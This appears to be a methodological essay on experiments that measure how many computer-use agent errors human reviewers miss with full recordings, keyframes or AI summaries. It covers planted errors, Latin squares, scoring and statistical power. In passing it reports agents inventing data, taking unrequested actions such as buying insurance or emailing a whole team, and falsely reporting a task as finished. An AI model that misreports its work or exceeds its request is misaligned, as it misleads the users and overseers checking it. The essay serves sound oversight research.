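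In a hypothetical example, reviewers catch 90% of errors with the first kind of label, 20% with the second and 5% with the third. If 50%, 30% and 20% of the summariser's errors have these three kinds of label, reviewers catch 45% + 6% + 1% = 52% of errors and miss 48%. If the shares are 10%, 30% and 60%, they catch 9% + 6% + 3% = 18% and miss 82%.

A researcher who writes the labels by hand chooses how often each kind appears, such as false or vague, and that choice largely determines the result. Handwritten labels can still answer narrower questions, such as how much harm a false label does compared with a vague one. They can't show how many errors reviewers miss with real summaries, because that depends on how often the summariser writes each kind of label.

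Once the summaries are written, two people should sort the labels without knowing how reviewers did. The sorting questions should be as factual as possible, such as "Which date does the label give?" When Adeniji and colleagues asked two people to judge from agents' records whether the agent had verified a result, the two people's agreement was only modestly better than chance (kappa 0.29). An automatic detector also credited agents with checking whenever they repeated a calculation, even if they were stuck in a loop. A label such as "verified the trip details" could be just as hard to classify.

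### The planting table

Before the study starts, researchers should list every planted error, along with the properties that could affect whether reviewers catch it. In this invented example, each row is a separate booking, and the software saves one keyframe each time a page loads.

| Planted error | Seconds visible | Shown in a keyframe? | Revealed by the final screen? | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
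| June 13 instead of June 3 | 140 | Yes, in several | Yes | 3 |
| Aisle seat instead of window seat | 30 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Fare without the requested checked bag | 25 | Yes | Yes, as "0 checked bags" | 2 |
| Insurance box ticked by the website | 20 | Yes | Only through the $243 total | 2 |
| Insurance box ticked by the agent | 6 | Only through the $243 total | Only through the $243 total | 2 |
| Itinerary sent to the user's whole team from a pop-up window | 4 | No | No | 3 |

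Researchers can fill in the visibility columns only after making the recording and running the keyframe software. For a replay made of screenshots, they should count the screenshots that show the error as well as the seconds it is visible. The final screen should have its own column because some reviewers look at little else. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) similarly records whether each planted fault changes the agent's final answer, since a judge that sees only the answer can't detect a fault that leaves it unchanged.

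Severity should depend on the consequence for the user. A severity of 1 means the user can fix the problem in a few minutes at no cost, 2 means fixing it costs money or takes someone else's help, and 3 means the problem defeats the purpose of the task or can't be undone. The size of the mistake is a poor guide to severity. For example, one agent studied by Hu and colleagues miscounted a document's ten award categories as nine, then ordered nine trophies.

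Lù and colleagues also used how hard an error is to recover from to define their error classes, but they combined it with the kind of error. Under their scheme, an unwanted $29 charge and a message to the whole team would both be bad side effects, whereas a separate severity score distinguishes them.

Researchers need to set the severity scores before they see any results, because afterwards it would be easy to decide that the errors everyone missed were minor. They should also avoid making all the severe errors highly visible. Otherwise, they won't be able to tell whether reviewers caught those errors because they were serious or because they were on screen for a long time.

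### Matching the errors agents really make

To make planted errors representative, researchers need to know which mistakes agents make on their own. Hu and colleagues offer the most detailed guide to natural errors in computer use so far. They collected 619 failed runs by six agents on long tasks that often involved several applications, traced each failure to its root cause, and sorted the causes into twelve types:

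| Group | Share | Types |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 36.1% | Action with no useful effect (12.6%), misjudged progress (9.7%), misread state of the computer (8.0%), misread detail (5.8%) |
| Termination | 23.5% | Ran out of steps (12.7%), stopped too early (10.8%) |
| Planning | 21.2% | Invented data (9.1%), wrong scope, such as the wrong year (8.1%), misunderstood goal (3.9%) |
| Execution | 19.1% | Wrong button or control (7.3%), click or typing in the wrong place (6.0%), wrong text or setting entered (5.8%) |

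Invented data, wrong scope, misread details and wrong entries lead most directly to wrong values, and together they make up about 29% of the failures. An experiment that plants only wrong values therefore leaves out most natural failures, including ones that are easy to spot, such as a task the agent visibly didn't finish.

The twelve types don't include unrequested actions. The researchers studied runs that failed a checklist of task requirements, so a booking that met every requirement but also added insurance may well have counted as a success. Their figures therefore can't be used to decide how many unintended steps to plant.

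The mix also depends on the agents. About 83% of the test cases built from these failures came from the three weakest agents, which completed at most 18% of the simpler tasks that the researchers used to build the long ones. The other three completed 67% to 85%. A study of a stronger agent should start by collecting some of that agent's own failures.

Timing matters as well. Hu and colleagues define the root cause as the earliest action that the agent never undoes and without which the task could still have succeeded. The error horizon is the number of steps from there until the error becomes explicit in the recording:

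error horizon = step at which the error becomes explicit − step of the root cause

In one food order, the agent failed to open the user's order history at step 3, and the error became explicit 40 steps later, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished. The median delay was 17 steps, and 78.1% of errors took at least three steps to become explicit.

GUI-Reflection, a set of training examples for phone agents, contains successful sessions with artificial errors inserted, each followed immediately by a correction. The sessions average 3.8 steps, which is less than the time a natural error typically takes to surface. An error that the agent fixes at once would be useless in a study of missed errors, because nothing is wrong by the end.

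The wrong date in the Boston booking is visible in the next screenshot, which shows June 13. The missing bag could take much longer to appear. If the agent picks the fare at step 20 and the site first displays "0 checked bags" at step 37, the horizon is 17 steps. A good set of planted errors would include both short and long horizons, though a 12-step task is too short for a 17-step horizon.

In 60% of the natural failures with a known horizon, the evidence first appeared at the final step. Keeping the last screenshot may not be enough to preserve it, because the evidence may be a false claim in the agent's message. Some failures, such as running out of steps, can also become clear only at the end.

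Even a planted error of the right type can be too easy to catch. Mohammadi let a real agent handle 60 support cases, and automatic checks flagged 13, all because the agent had stopped too early. An AI judge caught 6 of these 13, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops. In the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that sounded like a resolution. None of the planted versions followed this pattern. The sample is small, and the same model acted as both agent and judge, but the gap is large.

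Wording can matter just as much. Mohammadi also planted four different false promises in the final message. The judge caught one of them, an apology that offered a voucher, in all 8 attempts, but caught the other three only once in 42 attempts. A study that plants only one kind of wrong date or one add-on could mislead in the same way, so researchers should vary them. They could move some dates by a day and others by a week, swap two digits in a price, or leave out a fee.

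### Checking the material before the study

Experts should first review each recording with the full footage, the original request and unlimited time. They should look for errors before they see the list of planted ones. If an expert overlooks an error but agrees that it is visible once someone points it out, the researchers should keep it in the study, because removing every error that experts overlook would leave planted errors that are easier to find than natural ones. If nobody can find the evidence for an error even after seeing the list, the full footage doesn't show it, and the researchers should repair or drop that error.

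Recordings meant to be clean also need to be checked for errors. Lù and colleagues began with 850 recordings that were supposed to match their instructions, and excluded 327 (38%) as examples of success because of reviewers' unresolved doubts. People had made those recordings carefully, so recordings by agents may well be worse. If an unplanned error stays in a "clean" session, a reviewer's correct report of it will be counted as a false alarm. Hu and colleagues had experts repair unrelated mistakes that came before the root cause, then checked that the repaired session still replayed correctly.

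As a last check, researchers can show pilot reviewers the recordings without the requests and ask which ones contain an error, to see whether anything other than the error gives it away. Reviewers should do no better than chance at spotting wrong dates. Lù and colleagues in effect ran this check when they withheld the instructions from an AI judge, and it found no obvious trace of the swapping. Unwanted insurance might look suspicious even without the request, so some of the clean sessions should include insurance that the user requested.

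If the request contains only one detail, reviewers also know exactly what to check. To avoid this, Farrag added to each conversation seven or eight other agreements that the design document stated or satisfied. A request for the Boston trip could specify the airline, a morning departure, a window seat and one checked bag as well as the date, and the agent would get all but one of them right.

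## How to compare full footage, keyframes and summaries in one experiment

It works better for every reviewer to use all three views, each on different recordings, than for each person to use only one. With one view per person, a few unusually careful people in the keyframe group could make keyframes look better than they are. The recordings have to differ because someone who has already found the wrong date in the Boston booking will recognise it immediately in the keyframes.

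### Rotating recordings through the views

A Latin square is a grid in which every item appears once in each row and once in each column. Here is one for three groups of reviewers and three recordings:

| | Recording 1 | Recording 2 | Recording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Full footage | Keyframes | Summary |
| Group B | Keyframes | Summary | Full footage |
| Group C | Summary | Full footage | Keyframes |

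Every recording appears in all three views, so an easy recording can't favour one view over another. Suppose people catch the error 80% of the time in recording 1, 60% in recording 2 and 40% in recording 3, whatever the view. If the groups are the same size, each view scores 60%. If everyone had instead watched recording 1 as full footage and read recording 3 as a summary, full footage would have scored 40 points higher than summaries only because the error in recording 1 is easier to catch.

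Zhao and colleagues used a two-display version of this design. Each of their eight participants saw one agent session in each display, and two people saw each session in each display. The FDA, the US medical regulator, also suggests Latin squares in *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance on testing software that marks suspicious areas in X-rays and scans.

Medical researchers often show people the same case twice. The FDA recommends at least four weeks between the two readings, so that readers forget the case. In *Roche Digital Pathology Dx whole slide imaging system* (Wharton, Ranger-Moore and colleagues, 2025), pathologists diagnosed the same tissue samples on a screen and under a microscope, more than 30 days apart. Showing each person the same case both ways gives a more precise comparison for the same number of cases. But an agent that booked the wrong date may be easier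 to remember than a tissue sample, and some reviewers won't come back after a month.

The square above still has a weakness. If everyone works from left to right, keyframes never come directly after a summary, only after full footage or at the start. A reviewer who has just watched an agent buy unwanted insurance may look for insurance in the next set of keyframes, which would make keyframes look better. This is a carryover effect. Adding three more groups solves the imbalance:

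- full footage, summary, keyframes
- summary, keyframes, full footage
- keyframes, full footage, summary

Using all six orders means each view directly follows each of the others equally often. This spreads the carryover evenly but doesn't remove it. In drug trials, researchers can wait for the first drug to leave the body, but reviewers can't unlearn what they have noticed. *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (Frattini, Fucci and Vegas, 2024) covers 67 experiments in which people tried several methods in turn. All came from papers that cited guidelines on handling carryover, yet only about 3% included it in the statistical analysis. A simple check is to compare the views using only the recordings each person reviewed first, before anything could carry over. That uses a third of the data, so it can only reveal a large problem.

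In a full study, a set of eight recordings takes the place of each single recording in the square. Here is a design that would work:

- 48 reviewers form eight teams of six, and the six members of each team take the six different orders.
- Each reviewer checks 24 recordings, eight in each view. Twelve contain one planted error and twelve are clean.
- Each team has its own 12 errors, so the study uses 96 different ones. Two members of the team judge each error in each view.
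- The clean recordings are error-free versions of sessions that another team sees with errors.

If full footage takes 12 minutes per recording and the two condensed views take three minutes each, each person reviews for 2 hours 24 minutes. That is too long for one sitting, so researchers should split the review into two or three sittings and randomise the order of the recordings within each set.

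### How many recordings should be clean

Half of the recordings in this design are clean, so it measures misses and false alarms equally precisely. Researchers sometimes neglect false alarms. *Five Multimodal AI Configurations Versus Anaesthesiologists for Pecto-Intercostal Block Classification*, a study of how doctors and AI models judge images of a nerve block, had 86 positive cases and only 29 negative ones. One expert wrongly flagged 34.5% of the negative cases, with a 95% interval from 20% to 53%. This design has 192 judgments of clean recordings per view, so a false alarm rate of 10% would have a margin of roughly four points either way.

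*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* also used an even split, with 250 cancers and 250 other cases, to use readers' time efficiently. At work, much less than half of the recordings would contain errors, so an even split will probably lower the miss rates, but a realistic share would take far too many hours of reviewing.

Reviewers shouldn't know how common errors are in the test. In *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, Lewis, Wells and colleagues (2026) told the people reading the mammograms that the test contained more cancers than usual, but not that it was 10 cases in 30. Researchers should also avoid putting exactly four errors in every set of eight, since a reviewer who notices the pattern may stop looking after the fourth. The three sets could instead contain three,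 four and five errors, and the rotation would still give each view an average of four per reviewer.

### What counts as catching an error

For each recording, reviewers should decide whether the agent did the task correctly. If they think it didn't, they should point to the place and say what is wrong. A report counts as a detection only if it does both. For example, "The calendar shows June 13, but the user asked for June 3" counts, but "Something is off with this booking" doesn't.

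If vague reports counted as detections, lucky guesses would inflate the detection rate. Suppose reviewers find 60% of the planted errors and flag 30% of the remaining faulty recordings on a hunch. They would flag 60% + 0.4 × 30% = 72% of the faulty recordings, so the miss rate would appear to be 28% when it is really 40%.

Vague reports can also put the views in the wrong order. People who see only a few screenshots may be more suspicious than people who have watched everything, as in this invented example:

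| | Full footage | Keyframes |
|---|---|---|
| Found the planted error | 60% | 50% |
| Flagged the rest on suspicion alone | 10% | 50% |
| Flagged in total | 64% | 75% |

Keyframes appear 11 points better but are 10 points worse. Results on the clean recordings would hint at this error, because the keyframe reviewers would probably flag about half of those recordings too.

In mammography, requiring readers to locate cancers correctly as well as flag them raised the miss rate by about a third. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025), in *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, analysed the results of 1,258 people who read mammograms for the British screening programme. On average, readers flagged 87.5% of the breasts with cancer but flagged and correctly located only 83.2% of the cancers, so the miss rate rose from 12.5% to 16.8%.

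A location rule can also be too strict. In *Finding cancer in mammograms*, a click counted only if it landed inside the tumour or on its edge, and many of the clicks counted as wrong were very close. For a recording, researchers could accept any moment when the error is visible, plus the next ten seconds for people who pause the video late. Someone reading a summary could point to the line that describes the step. Researchers also need to decide beforehand how to score indirect evidence. A reviewer who writes "the total is $29 too high" hasn't mentioned insurance, but has found the consequence of the error and could get the money back, so it seems fair to count that answer.

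Two people should score the reports separately without knowing which view each reviewer used. Someone else should first remove phrases that reveal the view, such as "in the fourth frame". Fregnan and colleagues had one researcher score the comments and a second check the scores, which is quicker, but the checker may be inclined to agree. Vague reports are worth recording separately because at work a vague suspicion might prompt someone to open the full footage.

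Researchers should count false alarms in the clean recordings and note any unfounded reports in the faulty ones. If a reviewer reports a real error that nobody planted, researchers should add it to the reference standard for every view that contains it.

### Confidence, time and opening the full footage

After giving a verdict, reviewers can rate from 0 to 100 how likely the recording is to contain an error. The FDA suggests asking for this rating immediately after the decision.

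The ratings help when reviewers are stricter with one view than another. For each view, researchers can calculate the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty recording received a higher rating than a randomly chosen clean one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 50% and perfect judgment gives 100%. Adding 20 points to every rating doesn't change the result, so strictness alone doesn't affect it. But this measure doesn't test whether reviewers found the right error, so it can't replace the miss rate.

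Researchers should compare the times of all reviews, not only the successful ones. Zhang and colleagues based their main comparison on the 88 reviews that ended in a correct answer and found a saving of 43 seconds. When they included all 112 reviews, the saving was 45 seconds. The two figures could easily differ more in another study, because people who miss an error often finish early.

Researchers also need a rule for interruptions. Wharton and colleagues left out readings longer than 30 minutes, under 1% of the total, because they assumed the pathologist had walked away. Some agent recordings take that long to check, so it would be safer to log when the mouse and keyboard are idle and the video is paused.

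Keyframes save less time if reviewers then open the full footage. If reviewing the keyframes takes three minutes, and in a quarter of reviews people also spend eight minutes on the footage, the average review takes 3 + 0.25 × 8 = 5 minutes. A study that logs only the three minutes would make keyframes look much faster to review than they are.

Access to the footage also makes it harder to tell what the keyframes achieved by themselves. One solution is to ask for a verdict based on the keyframes, then unlock the footage and ask for a final verdict. The FDA notes that in similar two-step designs, readers may make less effort at first because they know a second look is coming. It suggests withholding the second look for some randomly chosen cases, and revealing which ones only after the first verdict. Researchers could unlock the footage for a random half of the keyframe and summary reviews.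 The first verdicts would show how many errors people miss with the condensed view alone, and the final verdicts would show how many of those they then catch and how long that takes.

### Free review and an equal time budget

In free review, people check a recording until they are satisfied. This measures how many errors they miss with each view and how long they take. A company that checks every recording needs to know both.

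With an equal time budget, reviewers spend the same total time on each view, so the experiment tests which view lets them catch the most errors per hour. A company whose agents produce more recordings than anyone can check should care more about this.

The format with the lowest miss rate may not catch the most errors in a fixed amount of review time. Suppose full footage takes 12 minutes per recording and reviewers miss 20% of errors, while keyframes take three minutes and reviewers miss 35%. One recording in ten contains an error, and the company has ten hours for review. Reviewers could then watch 50 recordings in full and catch about four errors, or review keyframes from 200 recordings and catch about 13.

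| In ten hours | Full footage | Keyframes |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings reviewed | 50 | 200 |
| Errors in those recordings | 5 | 20 |
| Errors caught | 4 | 13 |
| Errors caught per hour | 0.4 | 1.3 |

If the company has 200 recordings, reviewers catch 13 of the 20 errors with keyframes. With full footage they catch only four, because they review only 50 of the recordings. If the company has only 50 recordings, reviewers catch four of the five errors with full footage and about three with keyframes, but keyframes take two and a half hours instead of ten.

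In general:

errors caught per hour = recordings reviewed per hour × share of recordings with an error × (1 − miss rate)

In this example, keyframes would catch more errors per hour than full footage until each keyframe review took 9.75 minutes, because 0.65/9.75 equals 0.80/12. False alarms narrow the gap. If keyframe reviewers wrongly flag 10% of the 180 clean recordings and someone spends 12 minutes checking each flagged one, that adds 3.6 hours. The rate then falls from 1.3 to about 0.96 errors per hour, still more than twice the rate for full footage. Errors per hour counts every error equally, however, so a view that catches many small mistakes could score higher than one that catches a few disastrous ones. Researchers should therefore report the rate for severe errors separately.

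To test a time budget directly, researchers could give people 30 minutes with each view and more recordings than they could finish. If researchers instead allowed three minutes per recording, people with full footage would have to skip most of it, and the result would show only which view is better for a three-minute check.

It is best to use different reviewers for free review and the budget test, so that people who have just worked against a time limit don't rush the free review too. Reviewers will also catch more errors per hour in the test than in ordinary work if half of the test recordings are faulty. The formula can correct for the share of errors, but not for reviewers being more alert when errors are common.

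### A model that allows for reviewers and recordings

The simplest analysis, which pools all the judgments for each view and compares the percentages, would get the percentages right but understate their uncertainty. It would treat four judgments by one tired reviewer as if they came from four people, and two judgments of the same well-hidden error as if they were about two errors.

A mixed-effects logistic model avoids this by estimating how much reviewers and recordings vary. Let p be the probability that a particular reviewer misses the error in a particular recording. The model is:

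log[p/(1 − p)] = b0 + b(view) + b(position) + u(reviewer) + w(recording)

In words, the log odds of a miss are the sum of a starting value and four adjustments:

- **b0** is the starting value, for a typical reviewer who watches full footage of a typical recording in the first part of the study.
- **b(view)** is zero for full footage, with one value for keyframes and another for summaries.
- **b(position)** allows for practice and tiredness in the second and third parts.
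- **u(reviewer)** is higher for people who tend to miss more.
- **w(recording)** is higher for recordings whose errors are harder to find.

The researchers assume that the u and w values each follow a bell curve centred on zero. They treat the reviewers and recordings as samples because they want their results to apply to other reviewers and recordings.

For example, suppose a reviewer misses 20% of errors with full footage and 35% with keyframes. The odds of a miss are 0.25 and 0.54. The odds with keyframes are 2.15 times as high, so b(view) for keyframes is the logarithm of 2.15, or 0.77. A less careful reviewer with a u of 0.5 would miss 29% with full footage and 47% with keyframes. Odds are hard to interpret, so researchers should convert the results back into average miss rates and report the difference in percentage points.

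This version assumes that switching to keyframes has the same effect on every error, which is unrealistic because keyframes show some errors and leave out others. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, avoid this kind of assumption by letting the effect of the experimental condition vary between participants and between items. Here, that means adding a separate adjustment for each combination of reviewer and view, and for each combination of recording and view. Without the recording-and-view adjustments, the model would still understate the uncertainty in applying the result to other errors.

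*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* recommends a single model that includes both kinds of variation (here, between reviewers and between recordings), because running a separate analysis for each still fails to keep false positives at the intended rate. Researchers can use the same model for reviewers' false alarms by analyzing the clean recordings instead of the faulty ones.

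Radiologists deal with the same problem in multi-reader multi-case studies, in which several readers judge the same cases. One common approach, the Obuchowski-Rockette method, starts with each reader's accuracy in each view and accounts for the readers having judged the same cases. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* used this method to analyze the area under the curve, and used mixed models to analyze the shares of cancers and harmless lumps that readers judged correctly. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) describes software that calculates how many readers and cases such a study needs.

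In many of these studies, every reader judges every case in every view, but here each person sees a given recording in only one view. *Expanding to Arbitrary Study Designs* (2023) covers designs like this, including ones that divide cases into batches. The mixed model is probably the easier choice, because it can also handle the missing combinations and works directly with misses.

### How many judgments the study needs

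Suppose the true miss rates are 20% with full footage and 35% with keyframes. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting such a difference, which is the study's power, with a 5% risk of a false positive if there is no difference. For two miss rates p1 and p2 with an average of m, the number of error judgments per view is:

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2))]² / (p1 − p2)²

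With rates of 0.20 and 0.35, m is 0.275. The numerator is (1.238 + 0.523)² = 3.10 and the denominator is 0.0225, so n is about 138.

We can check this by working backwards. With 138 judgments per view, the measured difference must be at least 10.5 points to be statistically significant. If the true difference is 15 points, the measured difference will vary around 15 with a standard error of 5.3 and exceed 10.5 in about 80% of studies, as intended.

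However, the formula treats all the judgments as independent. If each reviewer judges k errors in a view and the correlation between judgments by the same person is r, researchers can multiply n by:

1 + (k − 1) × r

With four errors per reviewer and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 1 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3. The requirement rises from 138 to about 180 judgments per view, or 45 reviewers. The design above has 48 reviewers, which fills the eight teams and gives 192 judgments per view. This correction may be slightly too cautious, because a careful reviewer does better in all three views, and some of that advantage cancels out when the views are compared.

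Judgments of the same error are also correlated, and for keyframes this can matter far more. In the invented example from the first section, the weaker keyframes showed the evidence for 60% of errors. Reviewers caught 80% of the errors shown and 10% of the rest, or 52% overall. Everyone who sees the same keyframes has the same evidence or lacks the same evidence, so their results are correlated by:

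0.6 × 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.1)² / (0.52 × 0.48) = 0.47

If researchers plant only 12 errors and 16 people judge each one with keyframes, the multiplier is 1 + 15 × 0.47, or about 8, so the 192 judgments are worth only about 24 independent ones. With 96 errors and two people per error, there are still 192 judgments, but the multiplier is 1.47 and they are worth about 130. Planting more errors is therefore a much better use of money than hiring more reviewers to look at the same few. Brysbaert and Stevens similarly warn that a psychology experiment with very few items may not reach adequate power however many people take part.

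Even 130 is a little short of 138, and it doesn't account for correlation within reviewers. The study would also compare three pairs of views, and testing each pair at the usual 5% level gives up to a 15% chance of at least one false positive. Dividing the 5% by three solves this but raises the basic requirement from 138 to about 185. Alternatively, researchers can name one main comparison in advance, such as keyframes against full footage, and treat the others as exploratory.

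Because these corrections interact, a simulation is the best final check. Researchers can use a small pilot study to estimate how much reviewers and errors vary, simulate several hundred studies, and count how often the planned analysis detects the difference. Brysbaert and Stevens did this by repeatedly drawing smaller samples from very large experiments, and found that a standard formula had been too optimistic.

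A check would also catch planned sample sizes that look too small. Fregnan and colleagues calculated that 92 participants would give 80% power to detect an odds ratio of 1.5. That is the difference between detection rates of 50% and 60%, which requires 388 people in each group by the formula above. Their calculation must have used different assumptions.

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean safe

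Small studies usually find no significant difference in miss rate between keyframes and full footage, even when the true difference is large. With 20 error judgments per view and true miss rates of 20% and 35%, about four out of five studies would fail to detect the difference. A company that wants to switch to keyframes would therefore be more likely to get the result it wants if researchers collected less data.

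Zhang and colleagues write that participants' trust in the selected pages didn't lower overall accuracy, because accuracy didn't differ significantly between the displays. But if we treat the trials as independent, the 95% interval for the difference in correct answers when the agent was wrong runs from 18 points worse with the selected pages to 32 points better. The study therefore can't rule out a serious loss of accuracy on those trials.

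Researchers need a non-inferiority test to show that keyframes are safe enough. They first set a margin, which is the largest acceptable increase in the miss rate when reviewers see keyframes instead of full footage. They then check whether the data rule out a larger increase. With a margin of 5 percentage points, the upper end of the confidence interval for the increase must be below 5 points.

If both views really have a miss rate of 20%, the number of judgments needed per view for 80% power in a one-sided 5% test is:

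n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.05² ≈ 790

With 790 judgments per view, the standard error is 2.0 points, so the upper limit is 3.3 points above the measured difference. The test succeeds if keyframes come out less than 1.7 points worse, which happens about 80% of the time when there is no true difference. With 138 judgments per view, the success rate would drop to about 27%.

Correcting for each reviewer judging four errors raises the requirement from 790 to about 1,030 judgments, which takes nearly 260 reviewers. At 2 hours 24 minutes each, they would spend over 600 hours reviewing, and correcting for different reviewers judging the same errors would add more. If keyframes actually raise the miss rate by 2 points, only 3 points of the margin remain, and the requirement before corrections rises to about 2,280 judgments. A 10-point margin would require only about 200 judgments before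 corrections, but it would allow the miss rate to rise from 20% to almost 30%.

Medical researchers run studies of this size. *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (2026) needed at least 640 cases, shared among four readers, to show that a computer model performed similarly to people. Wharton and colleagues used 2,047 cases and decided beforehand to accept accuracy up to 4 points lower on a screen than under a microscope. It was 0.61 points lower, and the 95% interval excluded a loss of more than 1.59 points. This is good evidence that switching to a screen reduces accuracy only slightly. A finding of "no significant difference" alone could not have provided that evidence.

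The right margin depends on how much harm the extra misses would do, and researchers must choose it before seeing the results. An increase of five points, from 20% to 25%, means a quarter more missed errors. An average can also hide a dangerous weakness on one type of error. If keyframes are no worse for three-quarters of errors and 16 points worse for the unintended steps that make up the rest, they are only 4 points worse overall and could pass the test. A company worried about unwanted purchases would need a separate margin for unintended steps, and around 790 judgments of those errors for each view.
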